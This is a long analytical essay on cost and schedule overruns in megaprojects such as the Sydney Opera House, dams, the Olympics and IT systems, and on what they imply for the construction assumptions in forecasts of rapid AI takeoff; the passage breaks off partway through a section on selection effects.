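# Megaproject overruns and the optimism of AI buildout forecasts

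## What an overrun is, and the argument built on it

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's actual cost exceeds its estimate, and a schedule overrun is the amount by which its actual duration exceeds its estimate. Researchers have spent decades measuring both in railways, dams and other large works, and their findings are the starting point for an argument about artificial intelligence. Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress require data centres, power supply and chip factories to be built quickly. If the planners of large projects are habitually optimistic, those forecasts are probably too fast. Weighing this argument requires care about what "overrun" means, because the size of an overrun depends heavily on choices unrelated to construction.

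### One building, several overruns

The Sydney Opera House is among the best-documented cases. In July 1957 the premier of New South Wales, Joseph Cahill, committed $7 million to a design by the Danish architect Jørn Utzon, with completion due in December 1963, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Sydney Opera House*. Queen Elizabeth II opened it on 20 October 1973. The chronology kept by Museums of History NSW gives a final cost, as of May 1974, of $102 million, leaving out the organ and the car park. (All sums here are Australian dollars. Australia gave up the pound in 1966 at two dollars to the pound, so an early estimate of £3.5 million is $7 million.)

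Scholars call a project of this kind a megaproject, meaning a very large, complex investment project that usually costs a billion dollars or more. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, notes that some writers reject any fixed threshold and would include a $100 million project in the right setting. The Opera House qualifies by that standard and comes close to the billion-dollar one, since Taylor, in *Opera House controversy*, puts its cost at $927 million in 2016 money. The project was also complex. Hoare (1973), the contractor's project manager, recalls in *The Sydney Opera House The Contractor and Some Aspects of Stage III* that work on the podium began before the engineers had settled the design of the roof. They then needed more than two years of computer work and model tests to find a buildable design.

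The formula for an overrun is short:

overrun = (outcome − baseline) / baseline

The baseline is the estimate against which one compares the outcome. With the 1957 figure as baseline, the overrun is (102 − 7) / 7, or 1,357%, which is the number that Google Arts & Culture's *The Surprising Story of the Sydney Opera House's Construction* gives. (A building that is 1,357% over budget cost between fourteen and fifteen times its budget; writers often mix up the two ways of putting it.)

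The overrun can also be measured from a later estimate, since the 1957 one was rough. Michael West Media's *Sydney Opera House* (2018) quotes Helen Pitt, who wrote a history of the building, as saying that a firm of quantity surveyors produced the 1957 figure for the competition judges in 20 minutes, and that Utzon himself never gave it. Three years later, NSW Parliament's *Sydney Opera House Act* (1960) set out a more considered estimate of £4.88 million, or $9.76 million, and forbade anyone to exceed it by more than 10% "under any circumstances". Measured from that estimate, the overrun is (102 − 9.76) / 9.76, or 945%.

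Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, argue for a baseline of this second sort, the budget at the decision to build. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor of programme management, has assembled some of the largest data sets on overruns. He and his co-authors want to know whether people approve projects on good information, so only the estimate they had at the time counts. Someone judging the contractors would start from the contract price instead, as some of Flyvbjerg's critics prefer. That would have been hard at Sydney. Hoare explains that the builders of the roof worked for their costs plus a fixed fee, because nobody thought a firm price possible, and that the contractor began planning the last stage before most of it had a detailed design.

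The size of an overrun also depends on which date is taken as the decision to build. Work on the Sydney foundations began on 2 March 1959, more than a year before the Act received assent on 19 April 1960, and the Act ratified contracts that the government had already signed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues distinguish the formal decision from the real one, which often comes much earlier, and say that overruns measured from the real decision are typically much larger. At Sydney, Cahill arguably made the real decision in 1957.

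The Sydney Opera House's overrun looks smaller when measured against a later baseline. The NSW government went back to Parliament for £12.5 million ($25 million) in the *Sydney Opera House (Amendment) Bill, 1963*, for $37.5 million in the *Sydney Opera House (Amendment) Bill, 1966*, and for a maximum of $85 million in another bill in 1969. The project's notorious overrun is 20% when measured against the 1969 maximum.

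The percentages so far are in current prices, so they include inflation. They compare 1957 or 1960 dollars with the dollars the government paid out over the following years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues insist on constant prices, with estimate and outcome at the same price level. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' long-run retail price index stood at 229 in 1957, 245 in 1960 and 385 in 1973. Restating the 1960 estimate in 1973 prices gives $9.76 million × 385 / 245, or $15.3 million, which reduces the overrun from 945% to 565%.

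That overcorrects, because the builders spent much of the money years before 1973, when prices were lower. Hoare's breakdown of the cost allows a closer calculation. He gives roughly $5.5 million for the podium, $12.5 million for the roof shells, $56.5 million for completing the building, $9 million for stage equipment, lighting and the organ, and $16.5 million for fees and other costs. If we deflate each item by the average index for the years of that work, spread the fees over the whole period, and apply the resulting ratio to the $102 million, the overrun against the 1960 estimate is about 740%.

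| Baseline | Estimate | Overrun in current prices | Constant prices, treating all spending as 1973 spending | Constant prices, spending dated by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement, 1957 | $7.0 million | 1,357% | 767% | about 1,000% |
| Act of Parliament, 1960 | $9.76 million | 945% | 565% | about 740% |

The last column is the best of the three, but it uses a retail index, which tracks shop prices. If building costs rose faster than shop prices, the real overrun was smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give 1,400% for the Opera House, which is close to the current-price figure against the 1957 estimate and far above what their own rules seem to yield. Even at 740%, the overrun is enormous. But for a project that ran over by 30% in a decade of high inflation, failing to adjust for it could account for the whole overrun.

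Time is simpler to measure, as Locatelli points out, because a month needs no adjustment for inflation or exchange rates. But the percentage overrun still depends on the starting point. The Opera House opened nearly ten years after the planned date of December 1963. From the start of work in March 1959, the plan allowed a little under five years and the job took about fourteen and a half, an overrun of roughly 200%. Measured from Cahill's commitment in July 1957, the overrun is roughly 150%.

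### The inside view and the outside view

There are two ways to forecast what a project will cost or when it will finish. A planner taking the inside view estimates the cost or time for each part of the project, such as the concrete, the roof and the stage machinery, and adds up the estimates. A planner taking the outside view looks instead at how similar projects turned out. The two forecasts can differ widely, because the inside view leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet, while past outcomes include the effects of problems that earlier planners didn't foresee.

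The Opera House offers a small example of people taking the outside view, reasoning from past cases, and being too pessimistic. When the team reviewed the programme in mid-1967, they set December 1972 as the target for completion. Hoare reports that this implied spending more than $1 million a month at the peak. Some people doubted it because only one earlier project in Australia had reached that rate, an airport terminal that was better suited to repetitive construction. The Sydney Symphony Orchestra played a test concert in the hall in December 1972. By then the builders, with much bigger budgets, had reached more than double the expected rate of spending.

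This case shows that a project can finish on time even when it goes over budget, and the date is what matters for AI forecasts. One case can't show which view forecasts better.

### Why a forecast of AI depends on construction

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability and its economic effects grow once AI begins to speed up its own development or the economy. It centres on a feedback loop. If AI systems do part of AI research, better systems can do more of it, so each improvement comes sooner after the last. A similar loop can run through the economy if AI raises output and people invest part of the extra output in more AI. The modeller writes these loops as equations, chooses numbers for the strength of each link, and calculates how capability or output changes each year.

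Some of those links are physical. Training and running AI systems takes computing power, which comes from specialised chips. The chips are made in factories that have to be built and equipped. Operators house them in data centres, which are buildings with the cooling and electrical equipment to keep computers running. Data centres need electricity, which may mean new power plants or grid connections. Each of these has a lead time, the time from ordering or starting something to having it in use.

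So if computing power grows quickly in a model, the modeller has assumed something about how quickly people can build. The assumption may be explicit, as a construction time in months, or implicit in a growth rate for computing power. Construction delays matter less to the result if the modeller assumes that better algorithms alone can drive the loop.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from overruns to takeoff forecasts goes like this:

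1. Large projects usually run over.
2. The cause is systematic optimism in their plans.
3. AI infrastructure is similar to those projects in the ways that matter.
4. Takeoff models take their construction speeds from plans of that kind.

Therefore takeoff models are biased towards speed.

Each premise could turn out to be false, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that large projects usually run over is statistical, and the Opera House does not support it, because people tell that story for being extreme. A fair sample of finished projects, measured against a consistent baseline in constant prices, would refute the claim if projects came in under their estimates about as often as over. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that 86% of the large transport projects in their data had cost overruns, so a critic would need better data or a reason to think that theirs over-represent bad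 projects. A critic could also accept the cost figures but deny that they apply to schedules. A data centre that opens on time at twice the price does not directly delay a takeoff, though it may use up money that would have paid for the next one.

"Systematic" errors are ones that tend to go in the same direction. The best-known psychological explanation for them is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own project while knowing that similar projects ran over. The premise would fail if overruns came mainly from something else. Planners might deliberately understate costs to win approval, which researchers call strategic misrepresentation. Approvers might tend to pick the proposal with the lowest estimate, so the chosen projects would tend to overrun even if estimates were right on average. Or clients might change their minds and ask for more.

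There are signs of all of these at Sydney. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the project "was built on lies". According to Michael West Media, the newspaper headline on Utzon's win in 1957 was "Cheapest to Build". After Utzon resigned in 1966, the new architects persuaded the government to pay for a substantially different building. Hoare reports that the original scheme had a main hall for both concerts and opera, and that the new architects gave each its own hall. They also added a cinema, a recording studio and a recital room, and extended air conditioning to the whole complex. Workers took down the finished steelwork of the main stage tower. Some of the money in the table above therefore went on things that were not in the 1960 estimate because nobody had yet asked for them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would answer that changes of scope are a familiar hazard, and that planners who leave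 no room for them are being optimistic.

The argument extends from railways and opera houses to data centres, so it matters which explanation is right. Planners in any industry could be honestly overconfident, but a habit of skewing forecasts to win public money might not carry over to a company spending its own.

Whether AI infrastructure is similar enough depends partly on what we compare it with. Locatelli, following Flyvbjerg, says that a set of past projects should be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. Evidence that the builders of completed data centres, power projects and chip factories mostly kept to their dates would refute the premise directly. Evidence that these projects differ from typical megaprojects in whatever makes those late would refute it indirectly. For instance, if builders put up nearly the same data centre many times,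 it may have more in common with Hoare's airport terminal than with his opera house. The answer may differ between the three kinds of infrastructure, and a data centre that is ready on time is of little use for AI if the electricity or the chips arrive two years later.

The claim about where takeoff models get their construction speeds is the easiest to check, because anyone can look in the models. It would be false if modellers relied on a realised trend, meaning a growth rate fitted to what was actually built rather than to what was planned or announced. Suppose someone in 1957 had wanted to forecast how many concert halls Australia would have by 1980. If they had added up the announced opening dates, their forecast would have been as optimistic as the planners were. They could have avoided this by extending the number of halls opened per decade, because past delays had already lowered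 that number. Slowing this second forecast further because builders are usually late would count the same delays twice.

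## The record for rail, dams, Olympic Games and IT systems

Before 2002, researchers who compared the cost of transport projects with planners' estimates mostly used small samples, and they disagreed about whether costs far exceeded the estimates or roughly matched them. Since then, Flyvbjerg and various co-authors have collected figures on thousands of finished projects of many kinds. Much of what is known about how often large projects overrun comes from their data, so how they gathered it and whether other people's figures agree are important.

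### Railways, roads, bridges and tunnels

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates made at the decision to build, in constant prices. The projects were in 20 countries, were completed between 1927 and 1998, and were worth about $90 billion. When an estimate from the decision to build was missing, the study used the nearest available one, usually from a later date, which tends to lower the measured overrun. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%.

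That average depends on the mix of projects. Rail ran over by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. Roads made up 167 of the 258 projects, which pulls the average down. With equal numbers of each type, it would be 33%. Many of the projects were much too small to count as megaprojects, and the cheapest cost $1.5 million.

Planners didn't visibly improve with practice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues knew the year of the decision to build for 111 of the projects, and found no significant trend in overruns over time among them.

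The sample was not random. The researchers considered all 343 projects they knew of with cost figures and rejected 85, more than half of them because the overrun had been calculated before the work ended. They think the result understates overruns, since managers with embarrassing records have a reason to withhold them. As a partial check, they looked at Swedish road projects whose figures came from the national auditor, and these had higher overruns than the sample's roads overall. One of their sources, Peter Hall's *Great Planning Disasters*, could bias the result the other way because it covers projects that went badly. But a book of case studies can't have supplied many of the 258 projects, and removing a few would hardly change the figure of 86%.

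Some promoters of projects object that an estimate at the decision to build is necessarily rough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that roughness alone would produce errors in both directions. Unbiased estimates would not easily leave 86% of projects above estimate, though they would tend to produce a positive average overrun, because a project can cost three times its estimate but can't cost less than nothing.

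### Dams, and the first good data on delay

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should we build more large dams?*, measured time as well as cost for 245 dams with walls over 15 metres high, built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. These dams are closer to megaprojects, with an average final cost of about $1.5 billion in 2010 prices. After adjusting for inflation, three in four cost more than the estimate at the decision to build. The average overrun was 96%, far above the median of 27%, because one dam in five cost more than double its estimate and one in ten cost more than triple.

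Later tables from the same group give 90% instead of 96%. The regional figures in the 2014 paper also support the lower number, since 40 North American dams overran by 11% on average and the others by 104%, for a combined average of 89%. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact value of any average in this literature.

Eight in ten of the dams in the study finished late. Ansar and colleagues measured each schedule from the date the main financiers and decision-makers approved the project to the start of full commercial operation. Dams took an average of 44% (2.3 years) longer than planned, with a median of 27% (1.7 years). The average is higher than the median because some delays were extreme, though less extreme than the largest cost overruns.

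Cost and schedule overruns were only weakly correlated in the dam data (0.17, after a transformation to reduce the influence of extreme values), so one can't infer a dam's delay from its cost overrun. The clearest example is North American builders, who kept average cost overruns to 11% but still finished 27% late.

Ansar and colleagues also found that dams' cost overruns were five or six percentage points larger for each extra year of planned construction. They infer that planners foresee less the further ahead they have to look. As with transport, estimates were no more accurate for recent dams than for old ones.

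### The Olympic Games

An Olympic host has a deadline that it can't move. Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier (2016), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, took as their baseline the bid book, the plan and budget that a city submits when it competes to host the Games. They counted only the cost of staging the events and building the venues, athletes' villages and media centres, leaving out new roads, railways and hotels. Of the 30 Games between 1960 and 2016, they found usable figures for 19. (The one for Rio 2016 was a forecast, because the study came out before the opening.)

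All 19 Olympic Games in the study went over budget in real terms. The average overrun was 156% and the median 90%, with a range from 2% for Beijing in 2008 to 720% for Montreal in 1976. Leaving Montreal out of the study's figures for individual Games lowers the average to 125%, but the median only to 85%.

The average schedule overrun for the Olympic Games was zero. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their cost. When other projects run into trouble, managers can accept a delay to limit spending, but Olympic organisers can only spend more. This complicates the argument about AI, because a company that badly wants its data centre by a certain month may also pay more to avoid a delay, and a large cost overrun could be a sign that it did.

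The Olympic data contain the only hint of improvement in these studies. The median overrun was 166% for Games before 1999 and 51% for the nine since, after the International Olympic Committee started a programme to pass experience from one host to the next. The difference is statistically significant, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that one or two more Games with triple-digit overruns would make it disappear.

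### IT systems, and why their averages disagree

Published average cost overruns for IT projects vary widely. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average of 27% across 1,471 projects. The average in a later, larger sample was 80%, and a table in the Olympics study gives 107%. Averages from earlier work by other researchers, listed in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), range from about 10% to 67%.

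The 2022 study covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, of which 4,677 had both an estimated and an actual cost. It compared actual costs with the estimates in the final business case. About half the projects came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies. The researchers asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed to share it, including some consultancies with many clients. On average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, but the median project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns.

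One reason for the disagreement is that a few extreme cases greatly raise the average. The largest percentage overrun in the 2022 data was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. It adds about six percentage points to the average for all 4,677 projects. A sample of 80 or 100 projects will usually include no such cases and have a modest average, but occasionally it will include one and have a very high average.

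The studies also measure overruns differently. Some researchers used company records, while others asked managers to recall an overrun or to rate the project on a five-point scale, which cannot record an overrun of 2,000%. Overruns also vary by kind of project, so two honest researchers with different contacts could easily get different results. In the 2022 data, public-sector projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, and systems for running a whole business did better than systems for managing supply chains.

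The 107% figure is harder to trace. The Olympics study cites 2011 work by Budzier and Flyvbjerg for it, but their article from that year gives 27%. They had probably enlarged the database between the two publications.

Few of these IT projects resemble a megaproject, as the median estimate in the 2022 data was $0.7 million. The researchers left out projects that clients had cancelled because nobody keeps final figures for them. Including them would presumably make the record worse.

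IT projects, like those in the dam data, can keep to their budgets and still finish late. *Overspend?* (2013), on public-sector systems, finds that the typical project is exactly on budget but 24% late. *Double Whammy* (2013) reports a schedule overrun of 55% for three projects in four.

### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner give IT projects as an example in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book in strategy+business, 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than 50% in real terms, and those projects overrun by 447% on average.

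Suppose 100 IT projects have equal budgets, and 82 of them finish exactly on budget while the other 18 run over by 447% each. The median overrun is zero, because more than half the projects have none, but the average is 18 × 447 / 100, or about 80%. Someone who has worked on a handful of these projects might well have seen no overrun, even though all 100 together would cost nearly twice what was planned.

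The 2011 figures follow the same pattern. One project in six ran over budget by an average of 200%. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average overrun, which was only 27%, so the other five in six must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

How fat the tail is can be put in numbers. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the cost ratios follow a power law. For a project already past double its estimate, the chance that its final cost exceeds x times the estimate is roughly

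(x / 2)^−1.3

With x = 4 this gives 41%, and with x = 20 it gives 5%. The chance of a further doubling is the same at every scale, so a project that has reached four times its estimate also has a 41% chance of reaching eight times. Under a bell curve, each further doubling would be much less likely than the one before, and a manager who assumed one would treat a twentyfold overrun as practically impossible. The researchers also tried a lognormal curve, which is skewed but has a thinner tail, and it fitted worse.

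The exponent, 1.3 here, sets how fat the tail is. (The 2022 paper gives it as 2.3 because it uses the formula for the density of projects at each size, which adds one.) If the exponent is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, this means the average of a growing sample never settles, because sooner or later a new extreme raises it. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 types of project and concludes that only IT has an exponent of 1 or less. If that is right, IT projects have no stable average overrun, and the spread in published figures is to be expected.

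### From solar farms to nuclear power

The widest comparison across types comes from an undated brochure by Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that Flyvbjerg and Budzier founded. The last column of the table below is not in the brochure. It is the average overrun that the other figures imply for projects less than 50% over budget, and because those figures are rounded it is good only to within a few points. (For the Olympics the calculation gives 21%, and the published results for individual Games give 22%.)

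| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share at least 50% over | Average overrun of that share | Implied average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 156% | 79% | 192% | 21% |
| Nuclear power | 117% | 53% | 205% | 18% |
| IT | 107% | 21% | 519% | −3% |
| Dams | 90% | 36% | 240% | 6% |
| Museums | 53% | 33% | 127% | 17% |
| Buildings | 51% | 25% | 158% | 15% |
| Rail | 42% | 31% | 111% | 11% |
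| Power plants | 36% | 17% | 211% | 0% |
| Tunnels | 33% | 26% | 102% | 9% |
| Bridges | 31% | 20% | 118% | 9% |
| Defence | 28% | 27% | 135% | −12% |
| Roads | 25% | 14% | 111% | 11% |
| Thermal power | 13% | 14% | 79% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% | 166% | 1% |
| Wind power | 8% | 0% | – | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% | 3% | 50% | −1% |

Project types with similar average cost overruns can differ in how those overruns are distributed. The averages for nuclear power and IT are ten percentage points apart, but more than half of nuclear projects run at least 50% over budget, and even the better ones exceed their budgets noticeably. In IT, an overrun is no more likely than an underrun, and nearly the whole average comes from one project in five. Rail and road projects usually run moderately over budget, and some run far over.

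The brochure is marketing for a firm that sells a remedy for overruns, and it doesn't give the number of projects behind each row. The order of the rows has some independent support. Boston University reports that solar power and transmission lines had the best construction record in an energy-project study led by Benjamin Sovacool. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), an analysis of 11,011 projects, finds a similar split, with 8.3% of projects of highly modular types running more than 50% over, compared with 18.7% of projects of all other types.

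### The 91.5% figure

Flyvbjerg and Gardner's most quoted statistic is that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. It comes from Flyvbjerg's own database, which according to strategy+business holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, going back to 1910. The database combines figures his teams collected with figures from other people's studies. It is not freely available, so outsiders cannot easily check the calculation behind the 91.5%.

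The figure is less dramatic than it looks, because a project can fail by missing either its budget or its schedule. In the 2014 study, three-quarters of the dams went over budget and 80% were late. If the two were independent, 95% of dams would miss at least one target. The figure also counts small misses the same as very large ones.

The 91.5% figure is also slightly puzzling. IT projects made up about half of an earlier version of the database (5,689 of 11,123, according to the brochure), and about half of IT projects keep to their budgets. If the mix is still similar, at least two-thirds of those on-budget IT projects must have been late for 91.5% of all projects to have run over budget or late. That is possible, given the typical delays *Overspend?* found. Alternatively, the figure may cover only projects with data on both cost and time.

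### Public investments and their benefits

Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester used part of the database for a 2021 article, "The Cost-Benefit Fallacy". According to a summary on the economics blog Conversable Economist, they studied 2,062 public investments of eight types, including dams, power plants, railways and roads, in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. On average, every type cost more and delivered less benefit than planned, and the types with large cost overruns also tended to have large benefit shortfalls. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by between 50% and 200%, and that such errors probably lead governments to start projects that do more harm than good.

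The data are too thin for that last step. "Cost" here means the cost of construction, excluding maintenance and operation. "Benefit" means how much people used the project in its first year, such as the number of passengers on a new railway, and a railway may take years to fill up. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that projects with a poor first year tend to keep disappointing. Even if that is so, passenger numbers don't measure what the journeys were worth. Whether a project was worth building also depends on the forecast ratio of benefits to costs, not just on the size of the forecasting error. If planners forecast benefits of three times the costs and overstate the ratio by 100%, the true ratio is 1.5 and the project is still worth building. If they overstate it by 200%, the top of Flyvbjerg and Bester's range, the project breaks even. But a dam with the typical forecast ratio of 1.4 costs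 more than its benefits are worth even at the bottom of the range.

None of this affects the claim that projects overrun, which is the only claim the argument about AI depends on. Restricted access to the database is a more serious problem for that argument, because anyone checking the claim has to use data from another source.

### A check from outside

One such check for transport is the Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), for which Boston Consulting Group gathered data on 379 completed projects in 14 countries. The sample covered roads and railways costing over $500 million, and hospitals, schools and prisons costing over $250 million. The consultants started from a commercial database and searched public documents for costs and dates. They used the earliest public commitment to each project as the baseline.

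Transport projects cost 28% more than their estimates on average, the same as in 2002, but only 53% went over budget, compared with 86% then. Part of that gap arises because the consultants ignored overruns of 5% or less. The gap is still wide, and their early baseline should, if anything, have made overruns more common. They found an average overrun of 77% for transport projects above $5 billion and 26% for those between $500 million and $1 billion.

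The disagreement over delays is much sharper. About a third of the transport projects in the consultants' sample finished more than six months late, and the average schedule overrun for all the transport projects was 12%. Hospitals, schools and prisons averaged 9%. The table in the Olympics study gives 45% for rail, 38% for roads and 23% for bridges and tunnels. The two groups may have measured delays from different starting points, and the consultants excluded a third of their candidate projects for lack of published data, which could have removed some of the worst. Neither seems enough to explain such a large difference.

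The first premise of the argument about AI holds for the cost of dams, railways and Olympic Games, which usually exceed their budgets. IT projects do not usually exceed theirs, although their average overrun is positive, as it is for every type in the table. A separate team also found positive average overruns for transport. Hidden errors of ten or twenty points would reorder the middle of the table but leave solar power near the bottom and nuclear power near the top. The exact averages are unreliable, particularly for the project types with the fattest tails.

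The evidence that large projects finish late is weaker, although delay is what would slow a takeoff. They do tend to finish late, but average schedule overruns range from 9% to 45% depending on who measured and what they measured, and the average for the Olympics is zero. A project planned to take three years would finish about three months late at 9% and about sixteen months late at 45%.

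## Do overruns show optimism, deception or selection?

Large projects tend to overrun, but the argument about AI holds only if the cause is systematic optimism in project plans. The planning fallacy would be such a cause, but strategic misrepresentation, selection of the cheapest-looking proposals and changes of scope could all produce overruns without that optimism.

An average overrun can't separate these four explanations, but they differ in what else they predict:

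- The planning fallacy predicts that people will underestimate even when they have nothing to gain from a low figure, and that they will judge other people's projects more soberly than their own.
- Strategic misrepresentation predicts larger errors where funding depends on the estimate, and planners who privately know better.
- Selection predicts that the estimates for all candidate projects are right on average, and that the chosen ones overrun by more when more candidates compete.
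- Scope change predicts that the original design would have cost roughly what the estimate said.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) explains that their original account distinguished two kinds of information. The inside view relies on singular information, which concerns the task itself, such as its steps and likely obstacles. The outside view relies on distributional information, which concerns how long similar tasks took.

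Buehler and his co-authors looked for the fallacy in 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer asked each student for three submission dates: one predicted as accurately as possible, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and one assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

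| | Average days from the interview | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | – |

The average overrun was 64% against the students' most accurate predictions. It would be much smaller as a share of the time spent on the whole thesis, since the students were predicting only the time that remained. But the averages leave out four students who hadn't submitted two semesters later. The gap between the worst-case predictions and the actual time is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people's worst cases are too hopeful on average.

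Students who expected to take longer still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A set of forecasts can therefore rank projects well even if most of the predicted dates are too early.

This experiment rules out some of the other explanations. The students weren't competing for money with low estimates, and each had only one thesis, so nobody had picked the most optimistic plan from several. In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting. The participants talked mainly about how the work would go and little about how past work had gone. When they did recall missing earlier predictions, they blamed external, temporary causes. The bias disappeared when the experimenters had people connect their past experience to the prediction. Observers predicting someone else's completion time overestimated it.

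*Backward planning*, a study of whether planning from the finish backwards makes predictions more realistic, reports that other researchers have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. The closest case to construction, cited by Buehler and his co-authors, is from 1970, when professional engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power station equipment would take.

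Findings about student theses may not apply to railways, because a student can speed up or slow down at will. In Buehler's class survey, students said that they finished about three-quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline, much as the Olympics open on time. A reader commenting on *Planning fallacy*, a page on the forum LessWrong, argues that late work may show a lack of motivation rather than a misjudgement. The reader also quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who made predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. If this third-hand report is right, some of what looks like honest optimism is an attempt to impress whoever is asking.

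### Strategic misrepresentation

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) argues that overruns come partly from the planning fallacy, which it calls "delusion", and partly from strategic misrepresentation, which it calls "deception". Deception becomes tempting when one party acts for another and knows more than the other does. In the paper's example, a city wants the state government to pay for a tunnel. The city competes with other applicants, has the best information about the cost, and may lose the grant if it is frank about that cost. Its consultants want work on the next project. The politicians involved face an election every four years or so, while a large project typically takes ten to fifteen years from the start of planning to operation.

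The most direct evidence comes from interviews that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi held with officials, planners and consultants on British transport projects. One interviewee said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and added that it was hard to tell politicians, who knew that high costs would reduce the chance of national funding. Another thought that many consultants had an incentive to keep doubtful projects going. The planning fallacy doesn't explain why planners would privately have a more accurate figure than the published one, so the interviews are good evidence that deception happens, though poor evidence of how often.

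As evidence of deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare rail with roads. Rail projects run over by about twice as much as road projects. They also typically compete for discretionary grants, whereas highway agencies tend to receive a block of money to spend on roads. In a study of why traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects were inaccurate, "deliberately slanted forecasts" appeared as a main cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

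The comparison is suggestive, but it uses forecasts of how many people would use the railway or road, so it is not direct evidence about costs. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also point out that planners build roads more often than railways, which gives them more chances to learn from mistakes and would reduce honest optimism too. Competition for grants also makes selection fiercer, which can produce overruns without anyone lying. Rail should therefore do worse than roads under three of the four explanations.

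The 1957 figure for the Sydney Opera House shows how hard it is to tell a lie from an error. The 2009 article calls it a political budget, set low to get the project approved before an election, and quotes the architect's son, Kim Utzon, as saying that it was an eighth of the real budget. The other account is that quantity surveyors produced the estimate in 20 minutes. These could both be true, since a premier might have chosen to announce a hasty estimate because it was low. A database of overruns contains only the estimate and the final cost, which would be the same whether the figure was a lie or an error.

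Because the figures can't be used to tell these explanations apart, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suggest looking at the forecasters' circumstances. Weather forecasters get rapid feedback and have no reason to lie, and their forecasts tend to be unbiased. People who start small businesses mostly own them, so they have little reason to deceive anyone, but they get little practice at forecasting. A third of them think success is certain, although more than 80% of such ventures fail. Computer game makers have plenty of practice, but to discourage customers from buying a rival's game, they keep announcing release dates that they then miss.

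The games example is relevant to AI because it involves private companies spending their own money. A company building a data centre may want customers, investors or competitors to believe in an early completion date, even though it isn't applying for a transport grant. Private ownership doesn't ensure good estimates either. The RAND Corporation studied 44 chemical plants that used new technology, owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco, and found that they cost more than twice the initial estimates. But managers within a firm compete for its capital, so these overruns could reflect deliberate underestimates as well as honest optimism.

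In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024), the Swedish transport economist Jonas Eliasson notes that Flyvbjerg's earlier papers treat deliberate misrepresentation as the most important cause of overruns, while more recent ones emphasize optimism bias instead. Eliasson thinks that overruns by themselves don't prove either.

### Selection

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that Flyvbjerg's argument, that honest mistakes fall on both sides of the estimate, fails for projects that someone has chosen. Such mistakes may well cancel out over all the projects considered, but the record contains only those that went ahead, and a project is more likely to go ahead if its estimate is too low.

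The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Suppose that the true costs of the candidate projects have mean m and variance V. Each estimate equals the true cost plus an independent error with mean zero and variance W, so the estimates are unbiased. The variance of the estimates is V + W, and the share of it that reflects real differences in cost is

r = V / (V + W)

The best straight-line prediction of cost from estimate has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the estimates. The errors are independent of the true costs, so the covariance is just V and the slope is r. The line passes through the averages, which are both m. Therefore

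E[cost | estimate] = m + r(estimate − m)

This is exact if costs and errors follow bell curves, and otherwise it is the best linear approximation.

With m = 100, r = 0.5 and an estimate of 80, the expected cost is 90. Half of the apparent saving of 20 is real, and the other half comes from costs the estimator missed. The project overruns by 10 / 80, or 12.5%, on average, even though the estimators have no bias. A candidate with an estimate of 120 would cost 110 on average and come in under budget, but it probably wouldn't get built.

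An estimate of 80 need not be unusual. If true costs and errors both have a standard deviation of 10, the lowest estimate among eight candidates will average about 80. A project with that estimate has a 92% chance of costing more. Unbiased estimators under moderate competition could therefore produce an overrun rate close to the 86% found for transport projects, so that rate is weaker evidence of bias than it looked.

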